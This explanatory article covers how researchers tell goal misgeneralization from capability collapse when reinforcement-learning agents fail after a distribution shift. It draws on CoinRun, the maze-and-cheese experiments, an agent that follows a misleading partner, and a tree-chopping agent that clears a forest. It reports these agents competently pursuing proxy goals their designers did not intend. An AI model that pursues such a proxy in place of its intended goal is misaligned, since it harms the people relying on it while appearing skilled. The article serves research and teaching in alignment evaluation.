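# How to tell a retained skill from a changed goal when an AI system fails in a new environment

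## What a failed test can and cannot show

An AI system that performs well in training may perform badly in a new environment. Sometimes the system loses its skill and gets stuck or acts more or less at random. In other cases it keeps the skill but uses it to pursue a goal its designers never intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Both failures lower the score on the designers' task, so experimenters need measurements beyond the score to tell them apart.

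Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action, and some actions earn a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy towards behaviour that earns more reward. The agent acts in episodes, each with a start and an end, and the return is the total reward it collects in one episode.

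### The game of CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin stands at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and hitting any of them kills the character immediately. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates as many levels as the experimenters want.

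The game later became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released for research in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted the Procgen version for their experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their version, the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0.

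Training usually gives later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, the discounted return is $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. In CoinRun, an agent's return is $10\gamma^T$ if it touches the coin at step $T$ and 0 if it never does. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in both the 2018 and the 2022 experiments, a coin at step 50 adds about 9.5 to the return and a coin at step 500 adds about 6.1, so training favours an agent that reaches the coin quickly. Test scores normally leave out the discount, so each episode counts as 10 or 0.

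The 2018 experiment measured how well agents play levels they have never seen. Agents trained on only 100 levels scored about 99 out of 100 on those levels and about 67 on new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the better of the two network designs that Cobbe and colleagues compared scored about 98 on both. The new levels came from the same generator and still had the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that missed the coin had failed to get across the level, whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. The fall from 99 to 67 is therefore due to a lack of skill.

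Langosco and colleagues instead trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested them on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. Such a difference between the situations an agent is trained on and those it is tested in is called a distribution shift. The intended goal, which the training reward expresses, is to touch the coin. Throughout training, a different goal, getting to the right-hand end, required nearly the same behaviour. A goal that stands in for the intended one in this way is called a proxy goal. When the coin is halfway along the level, the two goals require different behaviour.

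### One score, two explanations

Suppose an agent averages nearly 10 points per level in training and 4 on levels where the coin has been moved (the figures are invented). Each episode scores 10 if the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise, so the agent touched the coin in 40 per cent of the test episodes. The average does not show why it missed the coin in the other 60 per cent. It may have run into an enemy, got stuck under a ledge until time ran out, or cleared every obstacle and gone past the coin to the far wall. Even the 40 per cent is ambiguous, because an agent that always runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin in its path. An agent that can no longer play and one that plays well but ignores the coin can therefore both average 4 points.

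In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills after a shift but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues described their CoinRun agents this way; the agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In capability collapse, also called "capability generalization failure" or "capability misgeneralization", the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. A typical case is an agent that has memorised one route and acts at random when it starts from a different place.

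"Goal" in these definitions describes behaviour. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), it is enough that someone can view the behaviour as a good solution to some task. The model does not have to represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

In the same paper, one agent fails in both ways, depending on what the experimenters change. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know in advance. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and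 swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles as well as before but followed the new partner, repeatedly losing reward.

In this world, the score gives some evidence of whether a failing agent kept its skill. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with a return of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the bad partner ends far below zero, which is hard to do by accident. CoinRun has no penalties, so returns cannot fall below 0, and a clumsy agent gets the same score as a skilled one pursuing the wrong goal.

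The difference also affects how to fix a failure. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates the reward those outcomes will bring. If the agent fails because it predicts badly, better prediction helps. If its reward estimates are systematically off, a developer who mistakes the problem for bad prediction and improves that part can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

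### Where the distinction comes from

The idea predates the experiments. In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle, from "malign" ones, in which it continues to act competently but pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik later matched his own two failure modes to these in *2-D Robustness* (2019).

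Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrated this idea with an imaginary maze in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The experimenters then put it in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The agent might go to the blue door. It might navigate just as reliably to the red objects, in which case its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues added in a footnote that the agent might also fail to generalize at all. A CoinRun experimenter has to distinguish the same three outcomes. But the paper is mainly about learned models that themselves search for good plans, a condition that the later definitions dropped.

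In a note from the same collaboration, Mikulik proposed that robustness has two dimensions, one for capabilities and one for alignment. It is usually measured as a single quantity, the gap between performance in familiar and unfamiliar situations. He observed that making capabilities more robust is good only if alignment becomes correspondingly robust. For some systems, he thought, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. He also conceded that the single quantity has clear metrics, while there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately.

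Two years later, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) published the CoinRun demonstration and three others in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, which used the older terms "objective robustness failure" and "capability robustness failure". The academic version, by Langosco and colleagues, adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and added a formal test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of mechanisms with no goal. Shah and colleagues widened the definition to any learning system, including language models, and described what a convincing example looks like.

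### Four claims an experiment has to support

Shah and colleagues held their own examples to three requirements:

1. The model behaves well in the training setting and then badly in the new setting, without any retraining in between.
2. It has clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the new setting.
3. There is some non-trivial task on which its behaviour in the new setting scores close to the best possible.

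Their definition also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, a condition the list leaves out. That makes four claims, and the experiment must rule out a rival explanation for each.

| Claim | In CoinRun | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the intended goal | It often fails to touch a moved coin, though it reliably touched the coin in training | The agent never played well, or the test levels are impossible |
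| Its skill persists | It still dodges enemies and crosses gaps | Capability collapse |
| Its behaviour serves some other goal | It heads for the right-hand end | Leftover habits with no destination |
| It could have pursued the intended goal | It could find and reach the coin where the coin now stands | The new task is beyond it |

A record of good performance in training provides most of the support for the claim that the agent misses the intended goal, but the experimenter also needs to check that the test levels can be solved. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99 per cent of Procgen levels are solvable but did not guarantee it for every level. Moving the coin can add impossible levels, so Langosco and colleagues only used places that the agent can reach. Goal misgeneralization also needs to be distinguished from cases where the designers wrote the wrong reward, in which an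 agent may score highly while doing something they dislike. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right and the agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

A claim of retained skill can be wrong because the test environment differs from training in more ways than the experimenters intended. Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, commented under the 2021 post that one of the models it examined had trained on the original CoinRun but was tested on levels based on the slightly different Procgen version. Its observations were therefore less familiar than if only the coin had moved. The agent coped, but if it had failed, the change of graphics might have been the cause, so the experimenters could not have attributed the failure to the moved coin.

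The word "non-trivial" in the third requirement matters when deciding whether the agent has another goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system, even a brick or a bottle cap, has an objective in a thin sense, since one can always define its goal as doing exactly what it does. A CoinRun character that stands frozen at the start gets a perfect score on the task of standing still. To credit the agent with a goal, the experimenter has to name a task that takes some skill, preferably before looking at the test runs. The experimenter must also rule out an agent that jumps whenever an obstacle is near and otherwise wanders, since it has kept its reflexes but isn't heading anywhere in particular. The named goal need not be the only one that fits. Langosco and colleagues granted that their agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level and not simply to the right.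 They held that one plausible proxy was enough for their purposes, although they went on to test the two against each other.

The two 2022 papers differ on whether goal misgeneralization requires that the agent could have reached the intended goal. Shah and colleagues require this ability and call the failure a capability failure when it is missing, but Langosco and colleagues do not, so the two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Langosco and colleagues introduce the subject with an agent that might not recognise the coin away from its usual place and competently runs to the wrong position. By their definition, this agent has misgeneralized its goal. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that depends on whether a little further tuning would be enough to make it collect the coin. If not, the agent lacks a skill needed for the intended goal, even if it jumps well.

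The stricter definition is more useful to someone who wants to repair the agent, because it separates an ability the agent has but doesn't use from one that training never produced. It also takes more work to apply. Recordings of the failed test can at least partly support the other three claims, but they provide little evidence for this one, because watching an agent run past every coin doesn't show whether it could have stopped for one.

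## Building test environments that separate the two goals

A good test environment moves the goal cue (whatever marks the intended goal in the scene, such as the coin) but still requires the skills the agent used in training. If the change also makes levels harder to cross or see, a low score could result from either a failure of skill or a changed goal.

### Which levels can separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines levels that separate two goals. In the paper's simplest environment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The intended goal $R$ gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese. The proxy goal $\tilde R$ gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the average discounted return that policy $\pi$ gets in level $\theta$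 under goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ the same under the proxy.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. In symbols, some $\pi \in \arg\max V^{\tilde R}(\cdot\,;\theta)$ has

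$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

In a T-shaped maze, the mouse starts at the foot of the stem, two steps below the junction. The top-left corner is three steps to the left of the junction, and a dead end is three steps to the right. With a discount factor of 0.999, cheese $d$ steps away is worth $0.999^{d-1}$ to a mouse that goes straight to it.

The level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is at the dead end, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing under the intended goal, while a mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns $0.999^4$, or about 0.996. The level is then $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below that value.

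The definition requires only one such policy, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing. A mouse could also visit the corner and then walk back to the cheese. That policy scores just as well under the proxy goal, because the corner gives reward only once, and it still scores about 0.990 under the intended goal. If the experimenter records only whether the mouse got the cheese, this mouse looks the same as one that went straight there, so the record needs to include the route.

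### How many such levels the agent saw in training

The same classification applies to the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another for levels that are mostly distinguishing, then drew the training levels from a mixture of the two:

$$\Lambda^{\text{Train}}_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{non-dist}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{dist}}.$$

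Here $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that come from the distinguishing generator. It ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 added for comparison. Every agent was tested only on levels from that generator.

When $\alpha$ is small, training does little to correct an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce this agent, which can then fail on almost every test level.

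This argument shows only that training can produce such an agent. In the corner maze, agents trained on random draws from the mixture kept misgeneralizing until $\alpha$ was about 0.1. In another maze, where the proxy was a dish that held the cheese in most training levels, an $\alpha$ of about 0.01 was enough to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement in CoinRun when they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. An experimenter who wants a clear demonstration should therefore keep $\alpha$ at or very near zero, and check for training levels that separate the two goals by accident.

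### Ways of changing the environment

Experimenters have separated the two goals in several ways, and each can also change something else. In the table below, the first three examples come from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

| Change at test time | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target | The coin or the cheese is in a new place | The distance to the target, and whether the agent can reach it |
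| Split two cues that coincided | After training on a yellow line, the agent meets a yellow gem and a red line | The objects are unfamiliar, and it is unclear which one the designers would want |
| Change the ratio of objects | Keys outnumber chests instead of the reverse | The amount of work, and the best order in which to do it |
| Lengthen the episode | A game with apples, shields and monsters lasts 200 steps instead of 25 | The situations the agent meets, which depend on how well it played earlier |
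| Replace another actor | The partner visits the spheres in a wrong order | Little in the scene, but the partner's path may still guide the agent around obstacles |

Some of these side effects are avoidable. In the dish maze, the cheese and the dish both appear in training, so neither is new when the test puts them in different places. But the result depends on how prominent each cue is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six channels of the agent's input and the cheese only one, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. When they gave each a single channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. In their version of the keys game, one kind of level has three keys and ten chests and the other has ten keys and three chests, so the mouse can open at most three chests in either.

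Longer episodes are harder to control because the agent's skill affects what it faces later. In the monster game, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters by the end of the familiar 25 steps, whereas a less skilled agent would be more likely to have some left. Shah and colleagues also describe a case with no separate test. An agent that never stops learning earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it gets better at chopping, it clears almost the whole forest and enters a situation it rarely met when it was less skilled.

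Moving the target leaves the fewest alternative explanations, because the objects and rules stay the same and the experimenter can keep the walls the same too. A program can also calculate the new distance to the target.

### The first maze experiment

In their first maze experiment, based on an idea of Hubinger's, Langosco and colleagues moved the target between training and testing. The original Procgen maze game puts the cheese in a random spot, but for training they always put it in the upper right corner. The agent, a neural network that saw the maze as an image, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. When they then tested it with the cheese in random places, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

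In that experiment, the corner predicted the cheese's location perfectly. Langosco and colleagues next tested less reliable proxies by training agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the upper right of the maze. They varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising.

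A level is distinguishing only relative to a particular proxy. When the region is five squares wide, the cheese is rarely in the exact corner, so most training levels penalise an agent that goes to the corner square and stays there, but hardly any penalise an agent that heads for the upper right and looks for the cheese when it arrives. Before calculating $\alpha$, an experimenter needs to consider more than one proxy that the training levels might allow.

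In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed networks from this sweep. The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area. The network trained with a size-5 region was less consistent, reaching the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes kept for analysis, and less often when the cheese was far away. The average success rate over random cheese positions therefore depends on how many of those positions are close.

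A wide region may also not help much if the cheese rarely moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar sweep, but they placed the cheese at a position drawn from the region in only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and kept it in the corner in the rest. Agents with ordinary training scored poorly on unrestricted test levels for every region size.

### What can go wrong when the target moves

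Moving the target can make a level harder or even impossible, but it can also make it easier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a wall on each square of their mazes with a probability of 25 per cent, which sometimes seals off the cheese. About 18 per cent of the training levels, with the cheese in the corner, had no solution, compared with about 7 per cent of the test levels, with the cheese in a random place. A corner is easier to seal off because it has only two neighbours, which are both walls about 6 per cent of the time, while an interior square has four, which are all walls only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A perfect agent would succeed more often in the test than in training, so an agent with the same success rate in both would have done worse in the test than it appears.

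To address this, the experimenter can calculate the shortest path to the target in every level before the test. If there is no path, every policy earns zero under the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing and the experimenter can drop it. The path lengths also let the experimenter compare levels of similar difficulty. Procgen mazes have no loops or sealed-off areas, so the mouse always has exactly one shortest route to the cheese, but the cheese may still be much nearer or further away than the corner was.

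A different problem arises when the target lies on the way to the proxy location. Suppose the cheese in the T-shaped maze is between the junction and the corner. A mouse heading for the corner runs into the cheese and the episode ends. The run counts as a success but gives no information about the mouse's goal.

The formal definition does not exclude this level. Since the episode ends at the cheese, the mouse can never get to the corner, and every policy earns zero under the proxy. Policies that avoid the cheese are therefore as good for the proxy as any other, so the level counts as distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed the definition to identify levels where training could discourage the proxy, but diagnosing a trained agent requires a stricter filter.

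Mini and colleagues looked for a "decision square" in each maze, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, like the junction of the T when the cheese is at the dead end. They discarded nearly half of 10,000 random mazes because there was no decision square or because the cheese was in the top-right five-by-five area, where it is probably only a few steps from the decision square. That left 5,239 runs. Mazes with loops can have several shortest routes to the corner, so an experimenter could require that the cheese lie on none of them.

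The change may also make it harder for the agent to recognise what it sees. Shah and colleagues turned the view upside down, which is an extreme case, but new colours or redrawn objects can have a similar effect. The safest approach is to reuse the training graphics exactly. The corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has no graphics to alter, because the agent receives three grids of yes-or-no values that mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

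Even then, moving the cheese also tests the agent's perception. If the cheese was always in one corner during training, the network has never received input showing cheese elsewhere in the grid. An agent that walks past the cheese may have a different goal, or it may not detect the cheese. Both explanations fit the networks that ignored cheese outside the five-by-five area, and choosing better levels cannot settle which is right.

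### Matched levels

Matched levels differ only in where the target is, whereas ordinary test levels also differ in their walls and starting point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 matched levels from one maze on a 13-by-13 grid. The target, a piece of cheese, is on a different square in each level, leaving out the walls and the mouse's starting square. They ran each agent for 512 steps in every level and coloured each square by the agent's average return per episode when the cheese was there. The resulting map shows which cheese positions the agent can handle.

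A map like this helps with all three problems. Because the walls and the start are fixed, a single calculation gives the distance to every square and identifies any that the mouse cannot reach. It is also easy to see which squares are on the way to the corner. An agent that always runs to the corner should succeed when the cheese is on its usual route and fail elsewhere, so its successes should line the path from the start to the corner. An overall average would count those successes in the agent's favour. Finally, only the cheese's position changes between levels in the agent's initial view, so unfamiliar walls or graphics cannot explain why the agent succeeds in one level and fails in another.

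The maps showed that agents succeeded with the cheese in more positions when $\alpha$ was higher or when the training method selected levels where they did badly. Some agents still had "blind spots", particular positions where they failed.

Failures at distant squares could mean that the agent cannot follow long routes or that it pursues the cheese only when the cheese is nearby. Mini and colleagues illustrated the effect of distance with two closely matched mazes. The straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner were the same in both, but the walk to the cheese was longer in one, and the network was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. An experimenter can check the first explanation by testing whether the agent reliably completes a route to the corner that is as long and winding as the route to the cheese it missed. If it does, length alone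 does not explain the failure.

The published maps cover only one arrangement of walls and, for each training set-up, one of the eight agents trained, so a pattern in them may not hold for other mazes or agents. They also show only the return, so readers can't tell from a low value on a square whether the mouse went to the corner or got stuck on the way.

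## Comparison runs that rule out a loss of skill

To find out why an agent's return is low, experimenters use comparison runs. In each run, they change one thing (the agent, the target or what the agent observes) to see what results a rival explanation would produce in the same environment. Each kind of run rules out only some explanations, so a convincing experiment needs several kinds.

### The sphere-visiting experiment

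In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) describe the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres. They built it to learn a task within a single episode by watching another player. At the start of each episode, a program picks a random circular order of the spheres, and the agent earns reward for visiting them in that order, in either direction. Five spheres have 24 circular orders, two of which earn reward, so a random guess has a one in twelve chance of being right.

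The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one, which also counts as a new start. It earns nothing for re-entering the sphere it has just left. An agent that follows its partner avoids losing points by guessing.

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with three partners: an expert that visits the spheres in a correct order, a bot that behaves randomly, and an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds that measured 32 by 32 metres and had five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. The partner stayed for the whole episode, whereas in training it often disappeared partway through. The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it, but it kept following the anti-expert too and scored far below a random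 policy.

The expert pairing also rules out unfamiliar distances as the reason the agent lost so much reward when its partner was wrong. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, the training worlds never reached the test world's size of 32 by 32 metres. The agent still coped with the longer distances when its partner was right.

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe this failure as behaviour they did not design, and Bhoopchand and colleagues had already reported it as a safety limitation. In one of their examples, the partner shows a wrong route for half the episode and then disappears, and the agent keeps following that route from memory. The agent therefore kept its ability to remember a route and navigate it alone, and to stay close to another player.

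### A deliberately broken agent

In one run, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down but kept the same trained network and the same kind of world, so the run shows what a loss of skill looks like there. Experimenters can also use it to test their measurements. If a navigation score is the same for the stuck agent and for the one that follows the anti-expert, they cannot use it to distinguish a loss of skill from a changed goal.

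Langosco and colleagues included a similar example for CoinRun in their conference talk slides, where they changed the contrast of the agent's input images and presented the result as a capability failure. Both examples are illustrations without scores. To use a broken agent as a benchmark, an experimenter would need to run it on as many levels as the agent being tested and score both in the same way.

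An agent may also lose only part of its skill. Langosco and colleagues simulated an agent in a simple grid that has memorised one route and starts from an unfamiliar place. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorised route, it follows that route to the end, so it sometimes arrives and looks competent on the last stretch.

Experimenters can look for partial losses by increasing the damage in steps, for example by changing the contrast a little more each time. Bhoopchand and colleagues similarly added increasing noise to the partner's movements. Their agent could learn and remember the route until the noise exceeded 30 per cent, and at 50 per cent it could still succeed by following the partner. A series like this shows which abilities fail first. If the agent being investigated scores about as well as a slightly damaged one, the experimenter cannot yet rule out a partial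 loss of skill.

### A random policy

A policy that picks its actions at random shows what an agent with no skill would score. In the sphere world, scoring far below that takes skill because of how the penalties work. To finish on −10, an agent must enter spheres at least 12 times, once for the opening point and 11 times for a penalty. Re-entering the sphere it has just left carries no penalty, so it has to keep travelling between spheres. A very low score is therefore evidence of navigation, even without a recording.

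Such a score does not by itself show that the agent chooses the wrong spheres systematically, because an agent could navigate well and still pick its next sphere at random. After a new start, two of the other four spheres are correct. Once the agent has made one correct move, its direction is fixed and only one of the four is correct, if turning back counts as a mistake. Over a long episode, this agent would lose about 0.2 points per sphere, while a perfect follower of the anti-expert loses one point on every sphere after the first. After 50 spheres, the random chooser would be at about −9 and the follower at −48. It is therefore worth comparing the agent with random actions to test its navigation, and with random choices of sphere to test whether its errors follow a pattern.

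A random policy can also serve as a baseline for indifference to an object. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, shields are useless once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues found that, at that point, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as a random agent, which would run into some by accident. The agent trained on 25-step episodes picked up more, which suggests that it was still seeking them.

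For the tree-chopping agent, they placed each policy on a scale between two reference policies. If $\rho^{\pi}_n$ is the return of policy $\pi$ with $n$ trees, $\rho^{b}_n$ the average return of a random policy and $\rho^{g}_n$ that of a policy that always goes for trees, the agent's "affinity" for trees is

$$a^{\pi}_n = \frac{\rho^{\pi}_n - \rho^{b}_n}{\rho^{g}_n - \rho^{b}_n}.$$

On the affinity measure, a random policy scores about 0 and a greedy one about 1. Each measurement lasted 200 steps, and a new tree appeared whenever the agent chopped one, so the number of trees stayed constant. Around the time the agent was destroying the forest, its affinity was clearly above zero even with only one to three trees. Later, when it had learned to let the forest recover, its affinity at those numbers fell to nearly zero. It still went for trees when there were seven or more, so it had not forgotten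 how to chop. An agent can therefore score like a random policy while still having the skill.

A random policy is a less informative comparison in CoinRun, which has no penalties. The main uncertainty there is how many of the agent's successes are accidental.

### An invisible target

Experimenters can estimate how often an agent touches the coin by accident if they hide the coin from the agent and still record each touch. Langosco and colleagues calculated this rate as a baseline for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, one that acts as if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin somewhat less often than such a policy would. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that the agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. They concluded that the agent earned its rewards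 by hitting the coin by chance on the way to the end.

The original experiment and the replication differ in several ways. PPO and V-MPO, in the table below, are two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory of earlier images | None | A recurrent layer with 256 units |
| Training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
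| Position of the moved coin | A random accessible place | A random horizontal position, from which the coin drops until it lands on something solid |
| What the experimenters report | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Average reward over 1,000 episodes |

It is hard to say which of these many differences explains the discrepancy. A policy with memory may treat a coin differently from one that reacts only to the current image. The coin's position also affects how often an agent runs into it, though the invisible-coin baseline should account for most of this effect if it uses the same positions.

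The choice of measure could also matter. The rate in the original experiment counts only episodes where the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. If seeing a coin in an odd place made the agent more likely to die or get stuck, this rate would fall even if the agent touched no more coins than before. Average reward doesn't have this problem, since the agent earns reward only by touching the coin.

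If the agent in the original experiment touched more coins when it could see them, the coin had some influence on its behaviour. It might have taken coins close to its path and ignored the rest. Its proxy goal would not be purely "go right", and it must have been able to detect at least some moved coins. The replication shows no sign of such an influence. That result is equally consistent with an agent that sees the coin and ignores it and with one that fails to recognise a coin away from the end wall. Hiding the coin cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

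Small influences are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent touches an invisible coin in 40 per cent of episodes and a visible one in 46 per cent. With 100 episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 6 could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points. Experimenters can learn more from the same number of episodes by running every level twice with the same random seed, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and looking for the point where the two routes separate. This would also show whether the coin attracts the agent in some levels and repels it in others, which an average can hide.

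Comparing runs with a visible and an invisible coin cannot rule out a loss of skill, because an agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle in every level will score close to zero in both, so its two averages will also match. The evidence that the agent in the replication could still play comes from videos that Shah and colleagues published, in which it dodges monsters and obstacles until the episode times out. They labelled these videos as cherry-picked and provided randomly selected ones alongside.

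### Hiding the partner

In the sphere world, the partner can be hidden in the same way. Bhoopchand and colleagues compared the agent's score with the partner present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$), and absent ($A_{\text{solo}}$). They combined these with the expert's own score $E$ into a measure of how much the agent gains from the partner:

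$$CT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}\right) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

An agent that ignores the partner scores about 0, since all three runs turn out alike. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing earns $E$ with the partner, about half of $E$ when the partner leaves halfway, and about 0 alone, so it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. An agent that follows and remembers scores close to 1. The paper's agent scored 0.85 in worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, so hiding the partner made a large difference, unlike hiding the coin in CoinRun.

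Bhoopchand and colleagues tested whether the expert's presence only triggered a skill that the agent could exercise without the expert's information. The expert demonstrated one of the two rewarded directions in some episodes and the opposite direction in others. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit that the agent completed correctly went in the direction it had been shown.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports the opposite result for new agents trained alongside experts in a different game. Their $CT$ was −0.056 ± 0.083, which is indistinguishable from zero. They averaged 14.4 achievements per episode with the expert in view, and the formula implies about 15.4 without it. The expert itself reached only 15.8, so the agents had little to gain by watching it.

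Hiding the partner also exposes a weakness in the sphere example. Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted one episode with no partner at all, and the agent could not solve the task. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent observes its own rewards, so in principle it could easily notice that it is visiting the wrong spheres. But it would then have to find the correct order by trial and error, which it may never have learned to do.

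This kind of training can teach an agent to work out the order by itself. In a small, flat world that never changed, an agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order alone. When the worlds grew as training went on, the agent kept relying on the expert and did not reach the last stage. The anti-expert run is therefore strong evidence that the agent kept its ability to navigate and follow, but weaker evidence that it could have pursued the intended goal. Under the stricter definition, the run counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little retraining would bring out the missing skill.

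### An agent trained on the test situations

An agent may also fail because the test levels are too hard for any agent of its kind. Experimenters can check this by training a new agent, with the same network design and algorithm, on similar levels. If the new agent succeeds, the design can learn to solve them. Its score also gives a realistic standard for the original agent. If the new agent averages 8 out of 10 and the original averages 4, the difficulty of the levels may account for 2 of the 6 points the original missed, leaving about 4 to explain.

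In their CoinRun replication, Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could appear in both training and testing, from anywhere along the level to only at the end. They drew its position in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, trained agents with 10 random seeds for each range, and kept the best version from each training run. Agents trained with the coin always at the end did poorly when it could be anywhere, but those trained with it in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

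This result is more informative than success after training on the full range would have been, because the agents trained on the last 20 per cent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level and still collected it. An unfamiliar coin position therefore does not stop a network of this design from reaching the coin once it has learned to pursue coins.

The coin's position in training varied more than "the last 20 per cent" may suggest. In steps of 10 per cent, the coin would have been at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. An agent running right would have run straight into some of those coins, but it would have been penalised for running past others.

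In the monster game, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps), dropped the best and worst of each ten, and tested the rest for 200 steps. The agents trained on 200 steps collected more apples and fewer shields than those trained on 25, so the same design could learn to play the long game better. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, although they had never played past step 100, so playing longer than in training was not in itself the obstacle. During training, the 100-step agents had met situations without monsters, which the 25-step agents rarely had.

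These comparison runs use different networks from the one that failed. They show what a network with the same design can learn, but the failed network's own training may have left it without the skill. An agent that has only ever run to the right may be unable to stop at a coin on a high platform, even if an agent with the same design and different training can.

### The same agent on unshifted levels

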